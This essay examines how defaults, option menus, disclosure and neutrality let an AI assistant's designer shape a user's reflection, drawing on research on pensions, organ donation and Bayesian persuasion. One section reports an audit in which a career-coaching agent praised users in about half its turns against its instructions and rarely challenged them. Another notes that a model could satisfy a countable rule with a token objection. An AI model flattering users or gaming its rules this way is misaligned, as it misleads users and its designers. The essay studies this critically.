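*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three explanations from earlier research. Keeping the default takes less effort than comparing the alternatives and changing the setting. People may also assume that whoever set the default thinks it is good for them. Finally, the default can act as a reference point. Once Ines thinks of Socratic questioning as what she already has, she judges the other procedures partly by what she would give up, and people tend to give losses more weight than gains.

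How much her choice means depends on which of these explanations applies. She has made a judgment, possibly a sensible one, if she keeps the default because she trusts the designer's advice, but not if she keeps it because the settings page is hard to find.

The best-known evidence comes from pensions. In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Previously, employees had to sign up. In the data that Goldin and Reck (2018) analysed in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, participation was 49.1% among employees hired under the old system and 85.9% among those hired under the new one. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, had found that many of the new participants also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.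 The default rate was 3% of salary, but the employer matched half of contributions up to 6%, so people who kept the default rate missed some of the matching money.

*For Better or For Worse*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, reports a similar pattern at three large firms. Participation exceeded 85% at all of them, but savers tended to stay at a low default contribution rate. A default can therefore help people start saving but hold them back from saving more.

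Madrian and Shea attributed the pattern to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. Goldin and Reck doubt the second explanation, because employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically would then have been expected to move their contributions to the default rate too, and they didn't. The objection isn't decisive, because those employees may have paid no attention to a rate that didn't apply to them.

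Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) reports an online experiment in which 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% agreed. The opt-in rule seems to have kept willing people off the register, although *In the Literature* (2005) notes that the sample was small. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries, where consent ranged from 4.25% to 27.5% under opt-in rules and from 85.9% to 99.98% under opt-out rules. Countries also differ in other ways, such as their public education programmes, so the experiment is better evidence of the default's own effect.

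Consent also doesn't guarantee donation. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes presumed consent as one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate, and stresses investment in the health care system that procures and transplants them. Similarly, a default reflection procedure changes the results of people's reflection only if the procedures on the menu produce different results.

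### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people chose between two options, the increase was about 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default reduced uptake.

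If researchers had published their successes but not their failures, the average would be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that assumes results should scatter symmetrically around the average and adds any that appear to be missing. It added eight, and the estimate rose to 0.80, which suggests that the missing results were large. This is only partly reassuring, because about 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. When studies differ that much, the scatter can be lopsided even if no results are missing. The 27 points are a rough guide to the kinds of default that researchers have tested.

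Two trained coders then judged how much each study's default was likely to work through effort, endorsement or a reference point. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or a clearer reference point, but their ratings of effort made no detectable difference. However, the coders were inferring participants' thoughts from descriptions of the studies, and the studies did not systematically vary how hard it was to switch. Governments sometimes change how hard switching is. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

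The finding on endorsement is more worrying for an AI adviser. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Ines consults the assistant because she trusts it, so she may follow its defaults more readily than those on a tax form.

Time to decide seems to matter as well. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) pooled four experiments with four pilot studies and found that a default favouring the desired action had a greater advantage when decision times were short. With longer times, the advantage was trivial or absent. Ines might reflect for weeks, but she will probably spend only a few seconds on the menu. A designer could slow her down there, but that might not be enough, since making philosophers wait fifteen seconds did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

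A default can be strong without changing many lives. Suppose 60% of people in Ines's position would stay at home after the debate and 40% after journaling. If making the debate the default moves 27 more people in every hundred from journaling to the debate, and they respond to it as others do, the number who stay rises by:

27 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 5.4 in every hundred

With these invented percentages for staying, a company with a million such users could keep 54,000 of them at home by changing which option is ticked by default. The trials that compared conversation with writing found much smaller differences on the outcomes they measured.

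### What people prefer apart from the default

Data on defaults in pensions and organ donation can't establish how many people change an AI assistant's settings or replace a social network's standard feed. Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret. If 95% of users kept Socratic questioning as their default, they might like it, or they might never have looked at the menu. To find out, a company would have to vary the default and see whether users' choices changed with it.

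Goldin and Reck show what it could learn by doing so. Suppose it offers only the debate and journaling, and assigns the default at random. When the debate is the default, 80% choose it. When journaling is the default, 30% choose the debate. Assume for now that defaults only attract, so nobody rejects a procedure because it is the default. The users then fall into three groups:

- 30% choose the debate regardless, because they choose it even against a journaling default.
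- 20% choose journaling regardless, because they choose it even against a debate default.
- 50% take whichever procedure is the default.

Half of the users are therefore consistent, and the share of them who prefer the debate is:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%

The method doesn't require any user to see both versions of the menu, but it does rely on three assumptions. The company must assign defaults independently of what users want. The default must not change which procedure users prefer. And users who would choose the same procedure under both defaults must be choosing the one they prefer.

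The choices don't show which procedure the 50% who follow the default prefer. The share of all users who prefer the debate could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if none of that group prefer it, to 80%, if all of them do. The company could report that most consistent users want the debate, but not that most users do.

The range widens if some users choose whatever isn't the default. Suppose they make up *d* per cent of users. The calculation above wrongly counted them in both consistent groups, so only 30 − *d* per cent always choose the debate regardless of the default, and only 20 − *d* per cent always choose journaling. The journaling figure can't fall below zero, so *d* is at most 20. At that limit, all the consistent users prefer the debate, but they make up only 10 per cent of the total, and the preferences of the other 90 per cent are unknown. The share of all users who prefer the debate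 could then be anything from 10 to 100 per cent.

If we assume that defaults only attract, the method implies that 63.2% of employees in the pension data were consistent and that 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The share of the whole workforce that preferred to enrol could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%. Goldin and Reck estimate it at 75.0% by assuming that employees of similar pay, age, sex and race have similar preferences whether or not they follow defaults. A different model, in which people follow the default when they have little at stake, gives 69.2%. Both estimates depend on assumptions about the employees whose choices don't reveal their preferences.

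A second experiment could reduce the guesswork by giving some users longer to choose, as White's results suggest. Suppose that, with more time, 75% choose the debate when it is the default and 45% when it isn't. Then 45% choose the debate regardless of the default and 25% choose journaling regardless, so the consistent group has grown from 50% of users to 70%. Of the extra 20 percentage points, 15 are users who choose the debate and 5 are users who choose journaling. If the extra time helped these users act on their preference and did not change it, three-quarters of them prefer the debate.

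Some of the users who follow the default may have no preference between procedures. Goldin and Reck allow for this view, and say that anyone who holds it should draw conclusions only about the preferences of the consistent choosers. That would be awkward for a company that wanted to justify its menu by what users want, because half the users in the example would have given it no guidance. People can also make the same mistake consistently. Someone might choose a flattering procedure under every default, and under this method, flattery would count as her preference.

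Using the same calculation on the results of reflection would be a larger error. A company might compare how many people decide to stay at home after the debate with how many do so after journaling, and conclude that those who would stay after either one "really" want to. But the calculation works only if the frame doesn't change people's preferences, and a reflection procedure may change what people want. The calculation can separate a preference for a procedure from the effect of a default, but it can't recover the values a person would have had without any procedure.

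### Adding and removing options

A designer can alter choices without changing the default. Suppose half of users choose journaling and half choose a debate. The designer then adds a second debate with different voices, and the people who like debates split equally between the two. Journaling still has 50%, but each debate now has 25%, so the designer can truthfully label journaling "most popular" even though nobody has changed their mind.

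An option that hardly anyone chooses can still affect which of the others people choose. A journaling programme with two hundred questions might make one with thirty look manageable. Goldin and Reck count such irrelevant alternatives among the frames that can influence choices. An option people had never considered is different, because it may be better than everything else on the menu.

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested both balanced options and a new one, using a procedure like the future selves on Ines's menu. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who faced a real decision in the coming year, usually about education, work or where to live. Participants named two options, A and B, and said which they leaned towards. The system aged each participant's photograph by thirty years, cloned their voice, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5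 to invent memories of a life in which an option had turned out well.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group talked with the future self who had chosen A, another with the one who had chosen B, and a third with both. A fourth group talked with both and with an additional future self, who had taken an option the system made up from the participant's goals. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might talk with a professor of bioengineering. These conversations lasted at least seven minutes in total. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way and moved on when they were ready.

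Among people who met both future selves, 34.2% (13 of 38) switched between A and B, compared with 10.8% (4 of 37) of the control group. Among those who met three, 20.0% (8 of 40) chose the invented option, while 2.7% (1 of 37) of the control group chose something other than A or B. The published p-values of 0.015 and 0.019 match a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.026 and 0.030, so both differences remain statistically significant, but a few different answers could have changed that.

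The evidence that a single future self persuades people is weaker than the abstract of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' paper suggests. Of those who met only the future self from option A, 18.4% moved towards A, compared with 8.1% of the control group. The researchers report a p-value of 0.068 for this difference, but a two-sided test on the counts gives about 0.31. Of those who met only the future self from option B, 15.4% moved towards B, but the paper gives the control group's rate as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another.

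Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing several future selves by default because they say a balanced presentation engages people without pushing them in one direction. In their data, eight people moved to A and five to B after meeting both, which is too few to show that the two selves were equally persuasive. Even if they were, balance would only mean that the shifts cancelled out on average. About a third of the people who saw the balanced version changed their preference within about 15 minutes. Some may have reasoned better about the decision, while others may have responded to a pleasant story in their own voice. The control group also had no minimum time, so part of the difference between the groups could come from spending longer on the question.

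A balanced menu could therefore still determine Ines's answer. It would help by preventing a company from steering most of its users abroad, but Ines might still decide differently under another design.

No group received the invented third option as a plain line of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding it from the effect of talking with a contented person who had chosen it. An added option might be valuable. If the assistant suggested a research job at a botanical garden an hour from her mother's house, Ines could be grateful for years. But the assistant would have selected that life from countless others, and she wouldn't see the ones it left out.

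Asking users how they felt would have revealed little of this, because the groups didn't differ significantly in how much their sense of agency or inner conflict about the decision changed. The researchers measured only people's intentions, so nobody knows how many would have followed through.

### Weakening the designer's hold on the choice

*Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* discusses features that affect a default's legitimacy, including whether the designer discloses its intent. It also examines whether making a default more legitimate makes it less effective. For pensions, a weaker effect is a drawback because the employer wants people to save. A company has no comparable reason to want Ines to debate instead of keeping a journal, so it should be content with a default that she finds easy to ignore.

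The most direct remedy is to have no default and make Ines choose. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* notes that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the economist and the legal scholar who popularised nudging, favoured this for organ donation and speculated that it could register as many donors as an opt-out rule. Johnson and Goldstein's figures of 79% for required choice and 82% for opt-out fit that guess. But Ines came for help with one hard decision and must first make another. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) describes a study of a Python course in which learners with more choice and information were more engaged but did not learn more. The study's researchers attributed this to the burden of deciding. Borchers and colleagues also distinguish who has the power to start, veto or override a decision from how the options are presented.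 Required choice gives Ines more of that power, but the designer still controls the order and labels of the options.

A company could instead choose each user's default at random. This stops it from steering everyone the same way and produces the data that Goldin and Reck's method needs. But people who follow defaults then get a procedure by chance, so the user with dyslexia may get journaling. Random defaults also make the overall figures misleading. In the earlier example, an even split would lead (80 + 30) / 2 = 55% of users to choose the debate, although 60% of consistent users prefer it. Goldin and Reck point out that an even split pulls the average towards one half, which could change the result of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority.

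Personalised defaults would suit more people if the predictions were accurate. An assistant that noticed Ines writing long messages late at night might start her with journaling. But it would need to collect personal information, and a tick marked "chosen for you" would look even more like advice. The company would also have to decide what to predict. If it predicted which procedure users would rate most highly, it could have the same problem with ratings as in Sharma's study. If it predicted from past behaviour, someone who had always avoided her family's opinions would get procedures that helped her keep avoiding them.

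Trying each procedure for an evening would let Ines choose from experience instead of descriptions. But the four procedures can come in 24 orders, and whichever she tries first may become her standard for judging the others. The trials might also start to change her views before she had chosen how to form them. And they would take time she may not have while her mother's illness progresses.

Reminders are less of a burden. After a week, the assistant could ask Ines whether she wants to keep the same procedure, which would help if she had meant to switch but hadn't. It would help less if using the procedure had already led her to approve of it. Frequent reminders could also be unsettling, since repeated demands were linked to career doubt in Soh's trial, though the link may not be causal. Ines could avoid some of this by setting the reminder date herself before she starts.

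None of these remedies adds procedures that the designer left out, but a company could do so by letting outsiders contribute to the menu. A carers' charity might offer a conversation that includes the parent, and a university might offer one with botanists who turned down posts abroad. But the agency recruiting for Ines's post could also submit a programme for finding out how adventurous she is. Someone would have to decide which procedures to admit, check that they worked as described and choose where they appeared. As the menu grew longer, Ines would also be more tempted to keep the preselected procedure.

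## Does knowing how the procedure works remove the designer's control?

Suppose the company adds a page called "How this works" to the assistant, and Ines can read it before her first evening. The page could contain any of four kinds of information, each of which can be published without the others.

| What the company discloses | What Ines might read |
|---|---|
| That a procedure is in use | "This assistant guides your reflection with a template" |
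| Its rules | "We discuss the care first, then the post, and stop when your answer has stayed the same for a week" |
| The direction in which it tends to move people | "Undecided users choose to stay more often when the care comes first" |
| Where other procedures would have led | "With the post first, you would probably have decided to go" |

The company can write the first two from its own files. The third requires an experiment on many users, and until someone runs one, even the company may not know the direction. The fourth is about Ines in particular. A trial could show what share of similar people went abroad after each template, but she can't go through both templates fresh, so anything more specific to her would be a forecast.

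Researchers who study transparency have often mixed together different kinds of disclosure. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, cites a survey of the field that counted nine separate things experimenters had disclosed to participants.

### A test with published rules

A person can correct exactly for an influence she knows about and still end up where the designer wanted her. Disclosure is meant to make that correction possible, just as someone who knows her bathroom scales read two kilos too heavy can subtract two kilos.

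Economists study this question under the name Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that the people receiving it understand how it is generated and respond rationally. In the standard example, which Robertson credits to Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

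Both of them know that 30% of defendants in such cases are guilty, so without further evidence she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor may choose any test he likes, but he has to publish how it works and report every result. He picks one that always reads "guilty" for a guilty defendant and reads "guilty" for an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty defendants test "guilty".
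- Of the 70 innocent defendants, 70 × 3/7 = 30 test "guilty" and 40 test "innocent".

Sixty defendants test "guilty" and half of them are, so the judge convicts all sixty. She knows that only thirty are guilty, and she knows the test's error rate. The prosecutor chose 3/7 because it is the highest rate of false alarms she will tolerate. If *f* is that rate, a "guilty" result persuades her only when

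0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*f*) ≥ 0.5, which requires *f* ≤ 3/7.

The judge makes no error of reasoning, but the test doesn't make her right more often. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the test, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70. A perfect test would have made her right about all 100, with 30 convictions. The prosecutor controls which test she gets, even when its rules are published.

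Suppose a recruitment agency pays for one of the exercises on Ines's menu. The post would suit 30 in every 100 people in her position, and she would go abroad for it only if she thought it at least 50% likely to suit her. Everyone the post would suit gets advice to take it, and so do three in seven of the others. The agency publishes these figures. Sixty in every 100 people now go abroad, though nobody has lied to them and none would have gone without the exercise.

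This case favours disclosure because it assumes there is a fact about whether the post suits her. If the exercise partly forms what she wants, as the toy model allows, she has no error rate to correct for.

### Which assumptions matter

The judge's decision is all or nothing, so a small change in her belief can produce a large change in what she does. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. The bureaucrat's effort rises with his opinion of the policy, but by less and less as that opinion improves. Any test that might raise his opinion might also lower it, and the effort lost after a bad result outweighs the effort gained after a good one. If the two begin with the same beliefs, no test helps the politician on average. Ines is more like the judge, because she either goes abroad or stays.

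The result also depends on how certain the judge must be before she convicts. A judge who was very averse to convicting innocent people might require a 0.8 probability of guilt. The prosecutor could then allow false alarms in only about 11% of innocent cases, and she would convict 37.5% of defendants. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can gain even from a judge who is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided he doesn't underestimate her aversion. If he used the 3/7 test with the stricter judge, she would acquit everyone. Ines could similarly protect herself by demanding more certainty before she gives up either her mother or her career, but the designer could adapt to that as well.

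The example also gives the judge only one source of evidence. If she could order a second test, or hear from a defence lawyer with a test of his own, the prosecutor would lose some of his control.

Finally, the prosecutor has to use the test he published. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers what happens when that is uncertain, for instance when a central bank follows its official reporting rule only some of the time and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. Suppose Ines thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the agency ignores its published rule and simply tells her to go. The advice would then reach everyone the post suits, and a larger share of the people it doesn't:

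0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2 ≈ 0.54

Given the exercise's recommendation, the chance that the post suits her falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.54), or about 44%, and she stays at home. A designer who wants to steer rational people with published rules therefore needs them to believe that those rules are the ones actually used. For this reason, an agency might welcome an honest auditor.

### Warning people about defaults

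Real people are less careful than the judge, so disclosure might affect them differently. They might ignore a warning, or it might make them suspicious enough to reject an option altogether. Researchers have tested this mostly with defaults.

In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked volunteers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors how to treat someone who is too ill to speak. The article reports 758 participants in one place and 1,027 in another. Half received a form with the answers that favoured prolonging life already ticked, and the rest received one with the answers that favoured comfort ticked. Before they began, the researchers told some of the volunteers that different people had received different defaults, so they had no reason to take the ticks as medical advice.

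| When people chose | Chose comfort, comfort ticked | Chose comfort, prolonging life ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Again, with nothing ticked, after learning of the default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

These figures are averages over five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that the warning may have weakened the default's effect but did not eliminate it. The last row is the most relevant to reflection. These people had finished a form, learned that its default could have influenced them, and received a blank form, but the first default still affected their answers. If the assistant told Ines afterwards about the order of topics and offered to start again, her second round of answers might well still reflect much of the first.

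In the same study, the default had no visible effect on answers to a more general question, whether care should aim at comfort or a longer life. More than three-quarters of people in every group chose comfort. People seem to have had firm views about the goal of care and much weaker views about ventilators, and the default changed only their answers about ventilators.

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports seven experiments. In one, 779 people imagined renting a flat and chose from fourteen upgrades. They took 8.8 on average when they had to opt out of the upgrades and 4.5 when they had to opt in. The gap was about as wide when people were told what the default was meant to do. In another experiment, a stall at a university gave away hot chocolate. With a sign explaining the default and its purpose, 90% of people took whipped cream when it came automatically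 and 2% did when they had to ask for it. Across four of the experiments, the default shifted choices by 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, which was not a significant difference.

Participants understood at least part of the disclosure. When the upgrades were luxuries that mainly profited the landlord, those who read it chose 4.9 upgrades instead of 6.1. But they cut back by a similar amount whether the upgrades were opt-in or opt-out. They had reacted to learning what the landlord wanted, and the default still affected their choices.

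In an experiment with real money, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, 2018) found that a default raised students' donations to a climate fund. Its effect did not change significantly when the researchers disclosed that it might influence people, that it was there to encourage donations, or both. Their working paper on the experiment reports that 214 students in five groups each had €10 to divide, with a preset donation of €8 in four of the groups. With only about 43 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of disclosure. The working paper also calls the result for disclosing only the default's possible influence somewhat inconclusive.

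Most of the studies in Michaelsen's review found no significant change in a default's effect when it was disclosed. In one study he mentions, disclosure reduced the share of people donating part of a small bonus from 62% to 50%. Other studies, including *Transparency effects on policy compliance* and *Transparent by Choice*, found that disclosure made defaults stronger. Michaelsen points out that a disclosure is itself a message from whoever set the default, and people may respond to its tone or to the courtesy of being told.

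He also doubts that these null results mean what they seem to. In several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure they had just seen. In other research, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had disclosed. If many people miss the warning and many others don't need it, the "transparent" and "opaque" groups know much the same things, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of real understanding.

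Researchers on nudging tend to welcome the overall pattern because it suggests that a government can be open about its defaults without making them useless. The pattern is discouraging for Ines, who would like disclosure to weaken the default.

### Trust without protection

Disclosure did change what people thought of the landlord. Participants in Steffel's flat experiment rated the choice's fairness 5.58 on a seven-point scale with disclosure and 5.25 without. In a follow-up with 817 people, those who learned about the default before choosing were more willing to deal with him again than those who learned afterwards (4.71 versus 3.95). This held even when he admitted he wanted a tax break.

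The company behind Ines's assistant could publish its template, gain her trust and keep all of its influence over her. Its influence might even grow, because defaults seem to work better on people who trust whoever set them. People who explain their methods may still deserve some credit, since a landlord who does so is more honest than one who hides them.

The default did weaken in Steffel's experiments when the researchers asked participants to jot down, before choosing, why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. The gap between opt-out and opt-in shrank from 4.4 upgrades to 2.4. Making people wait at least a minute without this task had no effect. Steffel and colleagues argue that a default leads people to think first of reasons for keeping it, and that people can know this without knowing how to stop.

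The assistant could copy the exercise by asking Ines, before the menu appeared, to write a line about why she would want to reflect alone and a line about why she would want company. That would weaken the default's effect more than a notice saying that defaults influence people, but about half of the effect would remain if she responded as Steffel's participants did.

### Do the published rules describe what happens?

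The disclosures discussed so far have been true. An accurate disclosure is harder to guarantee with an AI assistant, because its designer usually controls it by writing instructions in ordinary language, and a language model may not follow them. The company could publish those instructions in full and in good faith, and still describe a different procedure from the one users go through.

Nepal and colleagues compared what the career agent in Soh's trial did with what it was instructed to do. The instructions for the second round were to keep replies to one or two sentences, not to be "overly agreeable", and to ask "gently challenging" questions. The agent kept to the length limit in 72% of its turns and delivered its scripted ending in 98% of sessions. It praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, or about a third if brief markers such as an opening "Great" are excluded. In 1.2% of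 turns, it raised a doubt that the participant hadn't already mentioned, and 55% of participants heard no such doubt in four days.

The praise hardly depended on what people said. It followed about half of their messages, whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and 67% of those in which they committed to something.

Nepal and colleagues distinguish rules that can be checked by counting, such as a limit on sentences, from rules about manner. They report that the agent followed only rules of the first kind, but it broke some of those too. In the first round, its instructions required at least fifteen participant responses per session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. The instructions also required it to ask one question at a time, but it asked for two or more answers in about 40% of its turns.

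The same model ran under different instructions in the two rounds, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the wording's effect. The first instructions included nothing about challenging people, and the agent challenged them in 1.1% of turns. Adding an instruction to do so made almost no difference. A firmer warning against flattery may have helped reduce praise, which fell from 84% of turns to 52%. But the two rounds also involved different groups of people, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

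The figure for challenges is less certain than the others because the two human coders often disagreed about what counted as one. Where they did agree, the language model that labelled the full set matched them well. The exact rate of challenges could be off, but they were clearly rare. These results are for GPT-4o in 2025, and a newer model might do better. Nepal and colleagues present them as a baseline for that time and recommend repeating the audit for each model.

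If Ines had read the agent's instructions beforehand, they would have misled her. She would have expected the agent to challenge weak plans, so she could reasonably have taken its silence as a sign that her plan was sound. Someone with no instructions to read would have had less reason to draw that conclusion. Ines also couldn't have noticed the mistake from her own conversations, because she couldn't tell whether the agent had failed to object or had nothing to object to.

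The average figures also would not have let her predict what she in particular would get. The share of turns containing praise ranged from 24% for one participant to 73% for another. The agent also kept to its length limit less often as a conversation went on, doing so in 82% of early replies but only 62% of those after the fifteenth turn.

Harm does not depend only on whether the rules are followed. The forbidden praise had no detectable link to any outcome, but the demands for a decision, which the instructions called for, were associated with more doubt. A company could pass a compliance audit without ever having measured the effects of its rules.

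### Published documents about assistants

The distinction between countable rules and rules about manner is also useful for reading AI companies' general accounts of how their assistants should behave. Under Claude's Constitution, whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends on whether she would endorse it on reflection. No transcript can show whether Claude met that standard, because the reflection never took place. An outsider could come closer to checking Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics by asking it about the same dispute many times and counting the arguments on each side, but would still have to judge whether the arguments were equally strong.

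Even with perfect compliance, Ines would be unsure how her assistant was set up to behave, because businesses that build on Claude can switch off the balanced default. If her assistant were one of these products, she could learn from the document what the business is allowed to do, but she would need the business's own instructions to learn what it had done. A developer could require these businesses to publish any change that affects how their product handles a user's values. Some businesses would object that competitors could copy their work, but disclosing the changed behaviour without the exact wording could partly meet that objection.

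The audit suggests how a company could make its promises easier to check. Nepal and colleagues would replace "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per turn. They doubt that better wording would be enough to make the model challenge users, so they propose giving a second model the single job of raising one counterpoint per session, then logging and reporting how many it delivers. A report that 94% of sessions contained a counterpoint would be useful to Ines. But rules that are easy to check by counting are also easy to meet without serving their purpose, and a model could meet this one with a weak objection every evening.

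### What disclosure secures

Disclosure lets Ines refuse the procedure, which she couldn't do if she didn't know she was in it. A published template might be enough to make her close the assistant and phone her brother. In the prosecutor's case, the judge loses no accuracy by refusing, since she is right 70 times in 100 whether or not she looks at the test. But refusing a poor test doesn't produce a better one, and the two people Ines might most like to consult, her brother and her mother, both have a stake in her answer.

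Comparing the exercise with a rival, if there is one, does more to reduce the designer's control. Suppose a university offers an exercise that wrongly recommends the post to only one in seven of the people it wouldn't suit. Then 40 people in a hundred go instead of 60, and three-quarters of those who go are suited to the post. Ninety in a hundred make the right decision, compared with 70 under the agency's version. Anyone who sees both figures will choose the university's exercise, so the agency has to improve its own or lose its users. Without the published figures, the two exercises might look equally helpful.

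In the fourth kind of disclosure, the assistant would tell Ines that she would probably have decided to go if the post had come first. She would learn that her reflection had not settled the matter, but not which answer was better. None of the three main experiments on defaults set out to test this kind of disclosure, although it bears most directly on whether a result is the person's own.

Most users will never read the page, let alone work out a false-alarm rate, so much of the benefit depends on other people reading it for them. A carers' charity could point out that the template never mentions paid help, or a journalist could ask who funded the exercise on overseas posts. The procedure hasn't shaped these outsiders' judgments, as it may have shaped users' approval. But outsiders need more than the instructions. Nepal's team could identify the missing challenges only because they had complete,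 anonymised transcripts, and could link the agent's behaviour to doubt only because someone had also surveyed the participants.

Published rules also give Ines grounds for complaint if a company breaks them, and a true history to consult if she later wonders how she came to want what she does. A company that kept every rule would still have to answer a critic who thought the rules themselves favoured one kind of life.

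## Can a reflection procedure be neutral between values?

The company might answer this critic by promising that its procedure is neutral between the post and the care. The promise could concern what the company wants, how its assistant treats the two options, or which option its users end up choosing. Political philosophers have long argued over which of these kinds of neutrality matters when a state governs people who disagree about how to live, and their distinctions apply fairly well to an assistant.

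### Aim, treatment and effect

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes several kinds of neutrality. A state is neutral in its aims if it never adopts a policy to make one way of life more successful than another. It is neutral in its effects if, compared with a suitable baseline, its policies do not make one way of life more successful than its rivals. Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival ways of life equally, even if some then do better than others.

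One of his examples is a council that opens a playing field to any team that signs up. Most residents want softball, and the few who want cricket can't get a game together. Only the softball players gain much, but the council has treated both sports equally. Similarly, a philanthropist who gives two projects equal sums treats them equally even if one needed twice as much to succeed.

Patten thinks neutral aims are too easy to achieve and neutral effects too hard. A government might make the majority's church official only to make the state more respected, without taking a view on whether the church's teachings are true. Its aim would be neutral, yet an official church seems a clear departure from neutrality. Requiring neutral effects would rule out almost every policy. Even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive, since people are free to leave them.

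A designer can meet one of these standards and fail another, as some invented versions of Ines's assistant illustrate.

| How the company builds the assistant | Aim | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post comes first because "career" precedes "family" in the alphabet | Neutral | Unequal | More users go |
| Each option gets a twenty-minute film, and the post looks better on film | Neutral | Equal | More users go |
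| A sponsor who wants people to go pays for the same two films | Biased | Equal | More users go |
| The care gets a longer film to make up for the difference | Neutral | Unequal | No overall shift |

The company has to choose between giving the films equal time and giving them equal influence. Equal influence is a poor goal when people are mistaken about the facts. If most users had underestimated how lonely the post would be, accurate information should lead some of them to stay, and a designer who adjusted the films until they swayed equal numbers of people each way would be hiding something from them.

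Equal treatment has its own difficulty, because it needs a unit of measurement. Patten accepts that there must be some way to measure what the state contributes that doesn't reduce to measuring the results. Money works for the philanthropist. For a conversation, the designer could count minutes, words or arguments, but these can conflict. For example, explaining the course of a progressive illness may take four hundred words, while explaining the terms of the post takes one hundred. Some of Patten's critics argue that neutrality of treatment has the same weaknesses he finds in its rivals. For a reflection procedure, the problems would probably begin with the choice of unit.

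He describes three strategies for treating people equally. A state can keep out of the matter, as when it separates itself from churches. It can provide things that nearly everyone uses, such as a fire service. Or it can support each group in its own way, by building both a skating rink and a skateboard park. An assistant would be no help to Ines if it kept out altogether, but it could give her a notebook and a list of deadlines, which are useful whichever way she leans. It could also arrange one conversation with a botanist who went abroad and another with a daughter who stayed.

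Patten wants neutrality because he thinks people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the way of life they actually hold. He doesn't claim that this value is itself neutral, and he lets weightier considerations override it. His reason fits a council that taxes lacrosse fans to pay for other people's hobbies. It fits Ines less well, because she doesn't yet know which life she wants to pursue. In her case, equal treatment could protect the chance to find out without the designer favoring one side.

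### Facts without persuasion

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure meant to give no value extra weight. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, although it involves no therapist or illness. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and sees which of her desires remain. Brandt considered a desire irrational if it "cannot survive compatibly with clear and repeated judgments about established ..." (quoted in Murphy 1999).

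Brandt described this as value-free reflection because it relies only on information. Nobody uses evaluative language, relies on prestige, offers rewards or punishments, or induces an artificial mood such as relaxation. Ines's assistant could tell her how the illness usually progresses and what the contract says, but it couldn't call her a good daughter, mention that eminent psychologists had approved its advice, or begin with exercises meant to calm her.

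A desire passes or fails the test regardless of what it is for. Ines's wish to go abroad would be irrational if it faded once she had pictured the second winter at the field station, however admirable the research, while a wish to impress her old classmates would be rational if it survived. But Brandt restricts the scientific information to the science of the person's own day, and Loeb (1995) objects that this makes her good depend implausibly on when she lives.

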